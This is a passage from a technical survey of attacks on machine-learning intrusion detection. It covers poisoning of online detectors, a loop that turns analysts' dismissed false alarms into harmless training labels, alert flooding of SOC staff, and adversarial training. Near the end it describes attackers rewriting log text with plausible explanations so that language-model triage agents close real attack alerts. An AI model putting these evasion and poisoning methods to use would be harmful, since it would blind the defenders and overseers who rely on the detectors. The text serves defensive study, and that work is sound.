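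The example assumes that the attacker always knows $m$ and $T$ and keeps the same share. It also assumes that normal traffic keeps averaging 0, that the detector accepts all of it, that old flows gradually lose their influence on the mean, and that $T$ never changes.

Some of these assumptions favour the detector. Many detectors flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. With a mean of 3 and limits 3 above and below it, such a detector would reject roughly half of the normal traffic. The attacker would then supply two thirds of the data it learns from, and the formula would give a new mean of 6. The detector would then reject nearly all normal traffic, so the poisoning would also cause a flood of false alarms. If the operator recalculated $T$ from the spread of recent traffic, the attacker's values would widen the limits too, much as the chaff did with PCA.

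Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the same limit for detectors with many features. Their detector averages past data points to find a centre, and flags anything further from the centre than a fixed radius. An attacker who supplies a share $\nu$ of the data can shift the centre by an expected distance of at most

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} \text{ radii}$$

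If an attacker controls all of the new data, the number of points needed to shift the detector depends on how much past data it keeps. Let $n$ be the number of points it starts with and $D$ the required shift in radii. If the detector never forgets a point, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ new points, because each one counts for less as the history grows. With a window of fixed size $n$, the attacker needs only about $nD$. Starting from 1,000 points, a shift of 3 radii takes about 19,000 new points if the detector never forgets and 3,000 if it uses the window. A detector that never forgets is therefore harder to poison, but it is also slow to adapt to real changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

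Perfect memory helps much less over short distances. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 197 points with perfect memory and 180 with a fixed window. Short distances matter because real attacks may lie close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 1,000 real web requests and set it to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. They then measured 20 kinds of attack against it, and the typical examples were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

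An attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training data, depending on the attack, to shift the centre that far. In a simulation of one attack predicted to need 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The formula was therefore accurate in this case, although the attacker knew the detector's exact state at every step. Kloft and Laskov think that such a share would be very hard to supply on a busy website. It would be much easier on a quiet internal network, or for an attacker who already controls several machines there.

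Other detectors may be harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder that learned online from the signals of an industrial control system. It resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they tested. But they later helped develop algorithms that generate poisoned input for this kind of detector, so the result isn't a general guarantee.

### When people label the unusual cases

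Unlike the detectors above, a supervised classifier needs labels, and nobody can label a million flows a day. One solution is to have people examine only the inputs that look least like the training data.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector. The classifier labelled each file, and the detector ranked the files by how unusual they were. In most tests, people inspected the 500 most unusual files. To get malware through, the attacker had to fool the classifier and also keep the file out of that group.

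The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build surrogate models. To poison the next version of the system, the attacker made the same alteration to many harmless files. Reviewers correctly labelled these files harmless. The retrained classifier could then learn to associate the alteration with harmless files and misclassify malware that carried it as harmless.

Against the classifier alone, poisoning made small alterations more effective. Their success rate rose from 78% without poisoning to 86% with 1,000 poisoned files on one dataset, and from 72% to 88% with 4,000 on the other. Larger alterations worked almost every time without poisoning, so poisoning could raise their success rate only slightly.

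Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the drift detector's autoencoder, which has to keep different files apart so that it can reconstruct each one from a compressed representation. The small region around the centre of the harmless class can't hold many distinct poisoned files, so the model moves them outwards, where they look more unusual.

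In one test of a small autoencoder, the average distance from that centre roughly doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In the matching test of a larger autoencoder on the same dataset, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Neither attackers nor defenders can therefore rely on extra poisoned files having a particular effect.

The researchers made the attack easier by adding only poisoned files to the original training set. In practice, ordinary files would dilute the poisoned ones. The results may also not carry over from files to network flows, whose features depend partly on how other machines respond.

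### From dismissed alerts to harmless labels

A flood of false alarms could poison a classifier in a similar way, if the SOC uses analysts' verdicts as training labels:

1. The attacker sends altered harmless traffic, and the classifier flags it.
2. Analysts investigate the alerts and dismiss them as false alarms.
3. The system stores the dismissed flows with the label "harmless" and uses them in the next update.
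4. The new version accepts similar traffic, so the harmless decision region grows.
5. The attacker sends malicious traffic that falls in the new part of that region.

Patton and colleagues' 2001 idea of conditioning analysts to ignore an alarm had a similar aim, but here the model learns to ignore it too. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the flows in the flood are harmless and the attacker benefits when analysts label them correctly.

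The attacker's share of the training data can be much larger than their share of the traffic. In the example network, the flood adds 9,000 false alarms to the usual 1,000, so the altered flows make up 90% of the dismissed alerts but less than 1% of the traffic. The attacker has little influence if the operator retrains on a sample of all traffic. But if the operator retrains mainly on flows that analysts have examined, nearly all of the new harmless examples come from the attacker, far more than the 5.5% to 15.2% that Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed. Their formula doesn't apply directly to a supervised classifier, but a limit that depends on the attacker having a small share gives little protection when that share is 90%.

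The way analysts work also makes the labels one-sided. They review alerts, so they often correct false alarms. They rarely review traffic that the classifier passed, so most missed attacks are never labelled malicious. Huang and colleagues describe the same kind of bias in a spam filter, whose users are quick to correct spam in their inbox but less likely to notice good mail that the filter has removed. In a SOC, the bias would push the classifier towards classifying more traffic as harmless. During a flood, rushed analysts might also mislabel some real attacks as harmless.

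The last step is the least certain because malicious traffic must be able to carry the same alteration without being flagged for its other features. A model that learns to accept long sensor messages, for example, might still detect an attack by those other features. Edge-IIoTset can't be used to test this for Ahsan and Liu's padded messages because none of its attacks use the sensors' messaging protocol. The loop also ends the flood that drives it, since the altered traffic no longer raises alarms once the new version accepts it. The attacker then has to find a new alteration or start sending attacks that resemble the traffic the classifier now accepts.

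None of the experiments described here tests the whole loop, but several cover parts of it. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes close to steps 2 to 5, because correctly labelled harmless files teach the classifier to accept malware with the same alteration, but the drift detector selected those files because they were unusual, not because the classifier had raised a false alarm. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) covers the last two steps by examining harmless samples that an attacker designs to cause drift until the detector accepts a real attack. Ahsan and Liu's study covers the first step with real traffic. A full test would need analysts' actual dismissals, several rounds of retraining, and a malicious payload to send at the end.

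Poisoning can also produce false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by James Newsome and others on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise self-spreading malware. The attacker added features of harmless traffic to malicious samples. The samples were correctly labelled malicious, but the system then blocked harmless traffic with those features. An attacker could use this to make other people's ordinary connections set off a flood of false alarms, without altering those connections.

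### Protecting the updates

One defence is to limit how much extreme values influence what the detector learns. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the ordinary PCA in their detector with a version that measures spread using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. They also changed how the detector set its alarm threshold. A few extreme values have little effect on a median, so the new detector, called Antidote, was much harder to poison.

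Suppose the one-number detector tracks the median instead of the mean, and that normal values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data then shifts the centre by 0.14 instead of 0.33, and one who supplies 40% shifts it by 0.97 instead of 2. The protection fails once the attacker supplies half of the data, so a median wouldn't help much if an operator retrained on dismissed alerts and 90% of them came from the attacker.

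Operators can also vet new data before training on it. Huang and colleagues describe Reject On Negative Impact, a method that trains one model with a new example and another without it, then compares their accuracy on examples with known labels. If the new example causes substantially more errors, the operator discards it. In tests on a spam filter, the method rejected every message from an attack that filled e-mails with ordinary words. It also changed the filter's normal performance, lowering the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raising the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%.

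This method would probably work less well against the dismissal loop. A single altered harmless flow may not measurably change accuracy, and thousands of them may only change how the model classifies the kind of traffic the attacker plans to send, which a test on ordinary traffic wouldn't cover. Barreno and colleagues proposed testing each retrained model on known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. For a SOC that learns from dismissed alerts, the variants should include known attacks altered in the same way as the recently dismissed traffic. If the new model lets through variants that the old one flagged, the operator has a reason to stop the update.

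Limiting how much any source can contribute to the training data would reduce the attacker's share of it. An operator could count thousands of nearly identical dismissed alerts from one machine as a single example, or mix them with a much larger sample of ordinary traffic. An attacker could respond by using more machines and varying the alterations, but both require more work.

Delaying updates gives the operator time to notice a problem. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-positive rate before training on it. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the operator restores a safe earlier version and turns off learning for a while. In their experiments, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid frequent interruptions. However, waiting makes the classifier adapt more slowly, and an attacker's knowledge of it stays useful for longer.

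Restoring an earlier version of the classifier works only if that version has not been poisoned. After several weeks of gradual poisoning, yesterday's model may be nearly as bad as today's, so the operator needs older copies and a reliable way to compare them.

An attacker could even exploit the safety rule. If the operator estimates the false-positive rate by counting dismissed alerts, a flood would push the estimate over the limit and stop the updates, leaving the classifier out of date. Kloft and Laskov avoided this in their experiment by measuring the rate on a set-aside sample of harmless requests, which an attacker can't influence by sending traffic. An operator who does the same must refresh that sample as the network changes and keep the attacker's traffic out when doing so.

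## What does a flood of false alarms do to the people who read them?

In many security operations centres (SOCs), tier-1 analysts either close each new alert or escalate it to tier 2 for in-depth investigation. A closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). Wrongly closing an alert can therefore let an attack continue, while wrongly escalating one only takes up someone's time. During a flood of false alarms, tier-1 analysts have less time for each decision, and closing an alert is almost always correct.

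### What fills the queue?

SOCs rarely publish their data, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses network alerts from the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the SOC's monitoring software raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system dealt with 45% of them, for example by blocking the sender, which left about 13,800 a day for people. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each would take 115 hours, more than nine people can do in a normal working day.

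| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled scan by the SOC's own equipment. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that SOC staff attribute most "false positives" to benign triggers. Differences in what people count as false positives may partly explain why the rates cited in *CORTEX* (2025) range from 40% to nearly 99%.

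The altered sensor messages in the industrial study resemble benign triggers. Because the messages really are unusual, an analyst can't just blame the alarms on a bad rule and has to find out why a working sensor is sending padded messages. That probably takes longer than dismissing an obviously mistaken alarm.

Large bursts of harmless alerts also happen without an attacker. Security firms testing the Illinois SOC's network at its request caused 2.7 million alerts, most of them in early 2022. The 9,000 extra false alarms a day in the earlier example would have increased this SOC's usual volume by just over a third, and analysts might have mistaken them for another harmless burst.

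### Real attacks among the noise

Yang, Chen and colleagues also matched the alerts to 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. On the day an intruder exploited a previously unknown software flaw, only 18 of 124,154 alerts concerned the attack. On the day someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only 1 of 24,921 did. The SOC still found both attacks through its network alerts. The four attacks it did not find this way had raised no relevant alerts.

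In this sample, then, missing alerts did more harm than excess ones. But the sample includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered, so it would omit any attack that a flood of alerts had hidden completely.

Even when the SOC found an attack, it could take hours to respond. In November 2021, an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines. The first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst cut off the server at 07:11. By then the attack had raised 1,101 alerts. These did little to hide the intruder, because nearly all of them were about that one server and a typical machine on the network averaged 0.14 alerts in four hours. False alarms from other machines would have been a better distraction. The same intruder had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and the five resulting alerts had attracted no attention.

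Yang, Chen and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. They found no evidence that attackers chose non-working hours on purpose, but a flood of false alarms at night would reach fewer analysts.

They also cite the data breach at the US retailer Target, whose SOC received alerts before the attack but didn't act on them in time. Neither this breach nor the database intrusion involved a deliberate flood. Both are evidence that SOCs can overlook real alerts or respond late in ordinary conditions, but not that attackers create noise to make this happen.

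### How long does an alert wait?

Suppose a team investigates one alert every 30 seconds, in order of arrival, and alerts arrive at random. Its capacity $m$ is 120 alerts an hour. If $r$ is the load, meaning the arrival rate divided by the capacity, the mean wait in hours before an investigation starts is

$$W = \frac{r}{2m(1-r)}$$

| Alerts an hour | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 15 seconds |
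| 100 | 83% | 1.3 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 5.8 minutes |
| 117 | 97.5% | 9.8 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 29.8 minutes |

Alerts that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch. If a team can handle an average of 120 alerts an hour, an increase from 115 to 119 adds only 3.5% to the work but makes the mean wait five times as long. At 120 or more, the mean queue length keeps growing.

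Before the attack, the example network produces about 1,100 alerts a day, or 46 an hour, and an alert waits nine seconds on average. The flood raises the total to about 10,100 a day, of which the team can investigate 2,880. After one day, about 7,200 alerts are waiting, and a new one would wait 60 hours. If the team picked alerts at random instead of in order of arrival, it would reach about 28 of the 99 real ones.

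Ahsan and Liu simulated a milder case, with the same capacity and 115 to 119 alerts an hour. As they raised the share of false alerts from zero to 16%, the wait for genuine alerts rose from 56.37 to 154.32 seconds in a one-hour simulation, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a one-day simulation.

The daily figures can't be right as stated. Ahsan and Liu describe the waits as cumulative in one place and average in another. The formula gives average waits of 6 to 30 minutes at these loads, so 9.49 hours is far too long to be an average. It is also far too short to be a total, because 2,760 alerts waiting 5.8 minutes each add up to more than 260 hours. The unit may be a mistake, since 9.49 minutes would be close to the formula's result for 117 alerts an hour. The hourly figures are plausible as averages if each simulated hour began with an empty queue.

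It is also unclear why the waits rose at all. The simulation keeps the total number of alerts fixed, so false alerts replace genuine ones and the team is no busier. The false alerts are evenly spaced, which should, if anything, make the queue slightly shorter. The lowest and highest waits may come from different arrival rates, since the experiment varied those too. Chance may also have contributed, because each result is an average of only ten runs and waits vary a lot when a team is this close to capacity.

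A real attacker would add false alerts to the genuine ones. If the attacker added 16% to a load of 115 alerts an hour, the team would be over its capacity, and after a day a new alert would wait about 2.7 hours. The simulated SOC also has no false alarms before the attack, which is unusual, whereas in Illinois fewer than one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack.

The scenario behind the simulation would produce far more false alerts than the simulation does. Ahsan and Liu imagine 50,000 devices that each send one message a second, with 1% to 20% of them under the attacker's control. Even at 1%, and with 80% of the altered messages flagged, the attacker would cause about 400 false alerts a second. The simulation has fewer than 120 alerts an hour in total, and uses the 1% to 20% range to set the share that are false.

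### Interruptions and attention

In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) dropped the assumption in queue models that analysts work at the same speed however many alerts are waiting. They use "informational denial of service" for an attack that hides real attacks among many feints. It exhausts people's attention, memory and ability to reason, rather than a computer's resources as an ordinary denial-of-service attack does. They argue that prioritising alerts isn't enough when an attacker designs the feints for a particular team.

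In *RADAMS* (2021), the same two researchers modelled an analyst who may abandon one alert when another appears. Each new alert adds to the analyst's stress, which slows the analyst down only when it gets too high. They propose making some alerts less noticeable while the analyst is busy, for instance by showing them in a pale colour without a sound. A learning algorithm decides how many of the next alerts to de-emphasise, based on the source and seriousness of the one being investigated.

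In the simplest version, the analyst always switches to a new alert unless the system has hidden it. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which alerts arrive, $d$ the time that an investigation needs, and $k$ the number of alerts that the system hides during each investigation. If alerts arrive at random, the chance of finishing is the chance that no more than $k$ of them arrive in time $d$:

$$P_k = e^{-\beta d}\sum_{n=0}^{k}\frac{(\beta d)^n}{n!}$$

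Suppose an alert arrives every 15 seconds on average and needs 20 seconds of work:

| Alerts hidden per investigation | Chance of finishing an investigation | Share of all alerts fully investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% |
| 2 | 85% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 24% |

Hiding one alert at a time lets the analyst complete more investigations. Hiding more makes each investigation more likely to succeed, but the analyst ignores too many alerts. If alerts arrive twice as often, the best number to hide rises to three, and the analyst fully investigates only 18% of alerts. The chance of finishing an investigation depends only on the product $\beta d$, so halving the time an investigation needs helps as much as halving the number of alerts.

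Huang and Zhu tested the full model in a simulated industrial control room. Hiding three alerts, the most the algorithm could choose, was best for every category and reduced the risk by 16% to 20%. Risk means the expected cost in dollars, where each incomplete investigation costs $300 and each correctly identified attack earns $100 or $500. Huang and Zhu chose these values, and both the analyst and the attacks were simulated, so the reduction may not carry over to a real SOC.

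When the attacker had a fixed budget and feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks, the strategy also stopped helping once feints made up more than 80% of the total. If an attacker used 9,000 feints to cover 100 real attacks, feints would make up about 99% of the total. When feints cost half as much, the most damaging mix was about half feints and half real attacks.

Huang and Zhu point out that a large flood costs the attacker too, and call this the attacker's dilemma. They say the cost rises exponentially with the frequency of attacks, but each attack has a fixed price in their model, so the cost should rise only in proportion. They assume a real attack costs $0.04. If a feint cost a tenth of that, 9,000 feints would cost $36, which would deter hardly anyone. For an attacker who already controls a sensor, the risk of losing that access is probably a stronger deterrent.

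An attacker could exploit the remedy. If the system hides the next three alerts whenever an analyst starts an investigation, an attacker could trigger a false alarm just before a real attack to help hide the attack.

### Can an attacker use the SOC's own priorities?

Grouping is an obvious response to thousands of similar alerts from one source. The software in Illinois already merged repeated scanning alerts, and when Yang, Chen and colleagues used connection logs to separate them again, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Merging saved a lot of reading but removed details, and only 52% of the original alerts identified the machine under attack. After two years, the SOC deletes the logs needed to identify the rest. If the software merged alerts about a real attack with false alarms, they could lose the same details.

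Grouping by device also does not stop the intrusion. Ahsan and Liu note that an attacker with several devices can use some to trigger false alarms and others to evade detection. The SOC could then isolate every noisy device without stopping the attack.

Correlation combines weak signals about the same user, device or service into one alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company with 200 staff, allowing each method at most ten false positives a day. Passing risk scores between linked users, devices and services raised the share of detected attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%. When the company was ten times larger, the share of all attacks found within the same limit halved.

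Canale's recommended method gives more weight to signals from rules that rarely fire:

$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

Here $s$ is the signal's original score and $f$ is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A rule that fires 9,000 times a day keeps about 0.1% of its weight, so the flood mostly disappears from view, but so does a real attack that sets off only that rule. An attacker could therefore use harmless traffic to make a rule fire often, then carry out an attack that only this rule would catch. This automates the conditioning of analysts that Patton and colleagues described in 2001.

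An attack that sets off several rules would be harder to hide. Yang, Chen and colleagues could compare three of the successful attacks in detail with other alerts, and all three produced unusually rare combinations of alerts.

Reading alerts in a fixed order of priority has a similar weakness, because an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts the SOC rarely reaches. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) modelled prioritisation as a game against an attacker who knows the SOC's policy but not its next random choice, then searched for a randomised policy that limits the damage.

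Suppose a SOC receives 100 false alerts a day of type A and 100 of type B, and has time to investigate only one type. A missed attack costs $3 million if it is type A and $1 million if it is type B. If the SOC always investigates type A, the attacker chooses type B and causes $1 million of damage. If the SOC instead chooses at random each day, investigating type A 75% of the time and type B 25% of the time, either attack causes $0.75 million of damage on average, so knowing the policy doesn't help the attacker.

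If the attacker now adds 900 false alarms of type A, the SOC finds an attack of that type only 10% of the time, even if it spends all its time on type A. The expected damage is therefore at least $2.7 million under any policy. Randomisation helps against an attacker who looks for neglected alerts, but it doesn't give analysts more time to read alerts. Tong and colleagues assume that false alerts come from ordinary activity at a known rate, so their model doesn't cover this attack. They report that, under those assumptions, their policy worked better than the alternatives for both intrusion and fraud detection.

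A policy can also deter some attackers. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models people who weigh what they would gain by breaking an organisation's access rules against the chance and consequences of being caught, and who may decide not to try. Deterrence probably matters more for employees than for distant intruders.

### Language models as the first readers

Language models could largely remove the limit set by reading time, and the main limit would then be how often the model is wrong. In Canale's tests, Google's Gemini 4 took about six seconds and cost roughly a cent per alert, so reading the example network's 10,100 daily alerts would cost about $100 a day.

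When Canale let language models close alerts freely, the models removed 90% of the false positives they saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Tsegai and colleagues found even more misses when they gave a model one alert at a time and had it search the logs for evidence. They tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Across five common ways of organising the work, it missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

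The models often treated a failed search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, the model closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own decision didn't help, and one form of review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79.

Other results look much better. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly labelled 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another. But the second dataset had only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. According to Tsegai and colleagues, the test also supplied the relevant network recording with each alert, so the model didn't have to decide where in the organisation's logs to look.

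Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did nearly as well on a subset of the alerts. *CORTEX* similarly reports fewer false positives from a team of agents than from a single one.

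Going by its published rates, AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At those rates, the example flood would leave about 120 false alerts and 96 of the 99 real ones, which the team could read in under two hours. This estimate is optimistic because all but five of the attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of scanning on web servers, and the harmless ones were mostly routine events such as successful e-mail logins. An attacker would design false alarms to be harder to dismiss.

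Attackers can also try to trick the model into closing a real alert. Canale simulated an attacker who rewrote text in the logs, saw the verdict and tried again. Direct instructions rarely worked, but plausible explanations for the suspicious activity did. Among attacks that a smaller Gemini model would otherwise have caught, 22% got through on the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, 17% got through on the first attempt and no more did in the next three, although this test covered only 28 cases.

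Canale recommends sending the most serious alerts straight to analysts and letting a model close others only if it reports high confidence. The detectors found 127 of 209 simulated attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks, but it lost four attacks in a later test on new simulated data.

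The rule that sends serious alerts straight to the analysts, bypassing the model, would also send them convincing false alarms. If the SOC measured risk by the classifier's confidence, most of the false alarms from three of the four classifiers in the industrial study would reach the analysts this way.

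## Does adversarial training stop these attacks?

Adversarial training tries to prevent a classifier's mistakes, whereas sorting alerts deals with them afterwards. The defender alters traffic as an attacker might, keeps the correct label on each altered example, and trains the classifier on these examples along with ordinary traffic. Researchers usually report that the classifier then resists the attack used in training. They rarely check whether training against one kind of attack, such as evasion, has made the classifier more vulnerable to the opposite kind, such as false-alarm flooding.

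### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model weights, written $\theta$, that keep the average loss low. The loss $L$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered each flow in the most damaging way:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in P(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

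Here $x$ is a flow's features, $y$ is its correct label and $P(x)$ is the set of altered flows that an attacker could produce from it. The maximum is the current model's highest loss on any altered version $x'$ in that set. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this loss over the training data, and the minimum is taken over the model's weights. The label stays the same when the features change, so an altered attack still counts as malicious and a padded sensor message still counts as harmless.

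Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this min-max objective standard with their 2017 work on image classifiers. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) cites an intrusion detector that Abou Khamis and colleagues based on the same idea in 2020.

Finding the true maximum usually takes too long, so defenders approximate it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

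$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to determine whether raising each feature would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every feature by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead and usually finds a more damaging alteration.

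Defenders can produce the altered examples in several ways:

- They can make a fixed batch once, against the original model, and add it to the training data. This is cheap, but the retrained model may have new weak spots that the batch doesn't cover.
- They can regenerate the examples against the current weights throughout training, which is closest to the formula. If each search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations.
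- In ensemble adversarial training, they make the examples on several other models that they have already trained. The examples are more varied, so the classifier is less likely to learn the quirks of a single model.

None of the four adversarial-training experiments described below regenerated its examples during training.

### How one-sided training moves the boundary

Defenders often alter only malicious traffic. The training then penalises altered attacks that the model misses, but not altered harmless flows that it flags.

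In the two-feature classifier from earlier, the boundary is a straight line, with a harmless flow 0.3 from it on one side and a malicious flow 0.4 from it on the other. Suppose an attacker can move either flow by up to 0.5 in any direction. To resist evasion, training has to shift the line until the malicious flow is more than 0.5 away, which brings the line closer to the harmless flow, making false alarms easier to trigger. Training only on altered harmless flows shifts the line towards the malicious flow instead.

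| Training | Change needed for a false alarm | Change needed for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| With altered attacks | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With altered harmless flows | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| With both, balanced | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each shift of the boundary makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount. A curved boundary wouldn't solve the problem either. The two flows are 0.71 apart, so if each can move by 0.5, some altered harmless flows will have the same features as some altered attacks. The classifier must then give both the same label. No classifier can fully resist both attacks here once the attacker can make changes of more than about 0.35. The defender would need features that place the two flows further apart, or that the attacker can't change as much.

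A flexible model can instead extend the malicious region only around the altered attacks in its training data and leave the boundary elsewhere almost unchanged. This causes fewer extra false alarms but gives less protection against alterations that the defender didn't think of.

### Retraining on padded sensor messages

Ahsan and Liu trained against false alarms, which is unusual. They retrained their four industrial classifiers with 5, 10 or 25 altered sensor messages for every 100 original ones (4,151, 8,302 or 20,754 in total). They used four fifths of the altered messages for training and the rest for testing. They report that every retrained version correctly classified the altered messages as harmless.

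Even the smallest batch was enough. One likely reason is that none of the attacks in the dataset uses MQTT, the sensors' messaging protocol, so a model can classify all of these messages correctly by learning that MQTT messages are harmless whatever their length. The altered messages also came from a separate capture, which may have made them easy to recognise through incidental differences, like the spelling difference that Galal found in the same dataset.

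Ahsan and Liu examined the DCNNBiLSTM most closely. Its accuracy on ordinary test traffic fell only from 95% to 94%, but its results for some types of attack changed a lot. The table compares the original model with the version trained on 10 altered messages per 100. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Type of traffic | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
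| Port scan | 99% → 0% | 51% → 0% | 68% → 0% |
| SQL injection | 45% → 63% | 92% → 19% | 60% → 29% |
| Password attack | 90% → 44% | 14% → 89% | 24% → 59% |
| Malicious file upload | 67% → 61% | 46% → 37% | 55% → 46% |
| TCP flood | 83% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 83% |
| Harmless | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

These changes are hard to see in the accuracy figure because 71% of the test packets are harmless and only 1% are port scans. Ahsan and Liu report that the F1 score fell for eight attack types, but their eight include password attacks, for which the score more than doubled.

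In most of the new errors, the retrained model mislabelled one type of attack as another. The original model had labelled 7,761 of the 9,987 password-attack packets as SQL injection. The retrained model labelled 8,866 of the password-attack packets correctly, but it labelled about 73% of the SQL injection packets as password attacks. It also labelled 3,990 of the 3,995 port-scan packets as TCP floods, a mistake the original model had made about half the time.

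These attacks would therefore still raise an alarm, though with the wrong label. That is much less serious than missing them, but an analyst who receives an alert about a flood will look for an overloaded server, when the real problem is a machine searching the network for open ports. If the SOC ranks alerts by type of attack, the port scan may also get the wrong priority.

The figures for harmless traffic are only partly reassuring because they are rounded to whole percentages. A precision reported as 100% could still mean up to about 1,370 missed attack packets, or 1.3% of those in the test. A recall reported as 100% could still mean a false-positive rate of up to 0.5%, which would produce 5,000 false alerts a day on the example network.

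### Did the altered messages do the damage?

Ahsan and Liu attribute the worse results to adversarial training, but they didn't retrain the models on ordinary traffic alone for comparison. Padded sensor messages have little in common with port scans or SQL injection, so it isn't obvious why they would change how a model labels those attacks.

Results for the other classifiers were mixed. The SF-CNN-LSTM changed in almost the same way as the DCNNBiLSTM, and its F1 score for port scans fell from 65% to 0%. The CNN-LSTM-GRU's results for port scans were unaffected. At the highest ratio, its recall rose from 58% to 99% for SQL injection and fell from 80% to 36% for password attacks, the reverse of the changes in the other two models. The features of these two attack types may be so similar that small differences between training runs decide which label an attack gets.

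Chance is less likely to explain the results for port scans, whose F1 score was 0% in all six retrained versions of the DCNNBiLSTM and the SF-CNN-LSTM. But something other than the altered messages may have changed. The paper gives the original DCNNBiLSTM's accuracy as 99.64% in one table and 95% in another, so the figures from before retraining may come from a different set-up.

The Hybrid CNN-LSTM fared worst, as its accuracy fell from 97% to about 52% even with the smallest batch. If its test set had about the same share of harmless packets as the others, the model must have flagged at least a quarter of them as attacks, because mislabelling attacks alone couldn't have lowered its accuracy that far. The training, which was meant to stop false alarms, would then have caused many of them. Ahsan and Liu suggest that the model's 18 features were too few for it to learn the distinction.

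The appendix reports a harder test with new altered messages. Their topics, the labels that tell an MQTT server what each message is about, were random combinations of words from real topics, and the messages went to different servers. Two of the three retrained classifiers still recognised all of the messages as harmless. The third, the CNN-LSTM-GRU, whose results on ordinary attacks had held up best, recognised only 34.7% as harmless and would have raised false alarms for the rest.

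The perfect scores may be weak evidence that adversarial training works, because the new messages had the same kind of padding as the old ones. The DCNNBiLSTM's mistakes had depended mainly on message length, and the test changed a different feature that hardly affected them. A better test would search for new alterations that fool the retrained model.

Ahsan and Liu also did not test whether retraining had made evasion easier for attacks such as one sent in a very long sensor message.

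### Training on altered attacks

Most research on adversarial training targets evasion. An influential early example is *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (preliminary version 2020). They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a C-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They then altered 50,000 malicious flows using five attack methods that needed only the classifier's verdicts. The methods could change 22 features, mostly timing-related, by up to 20%. The most successful methods evaded detection 35.7% of the time.

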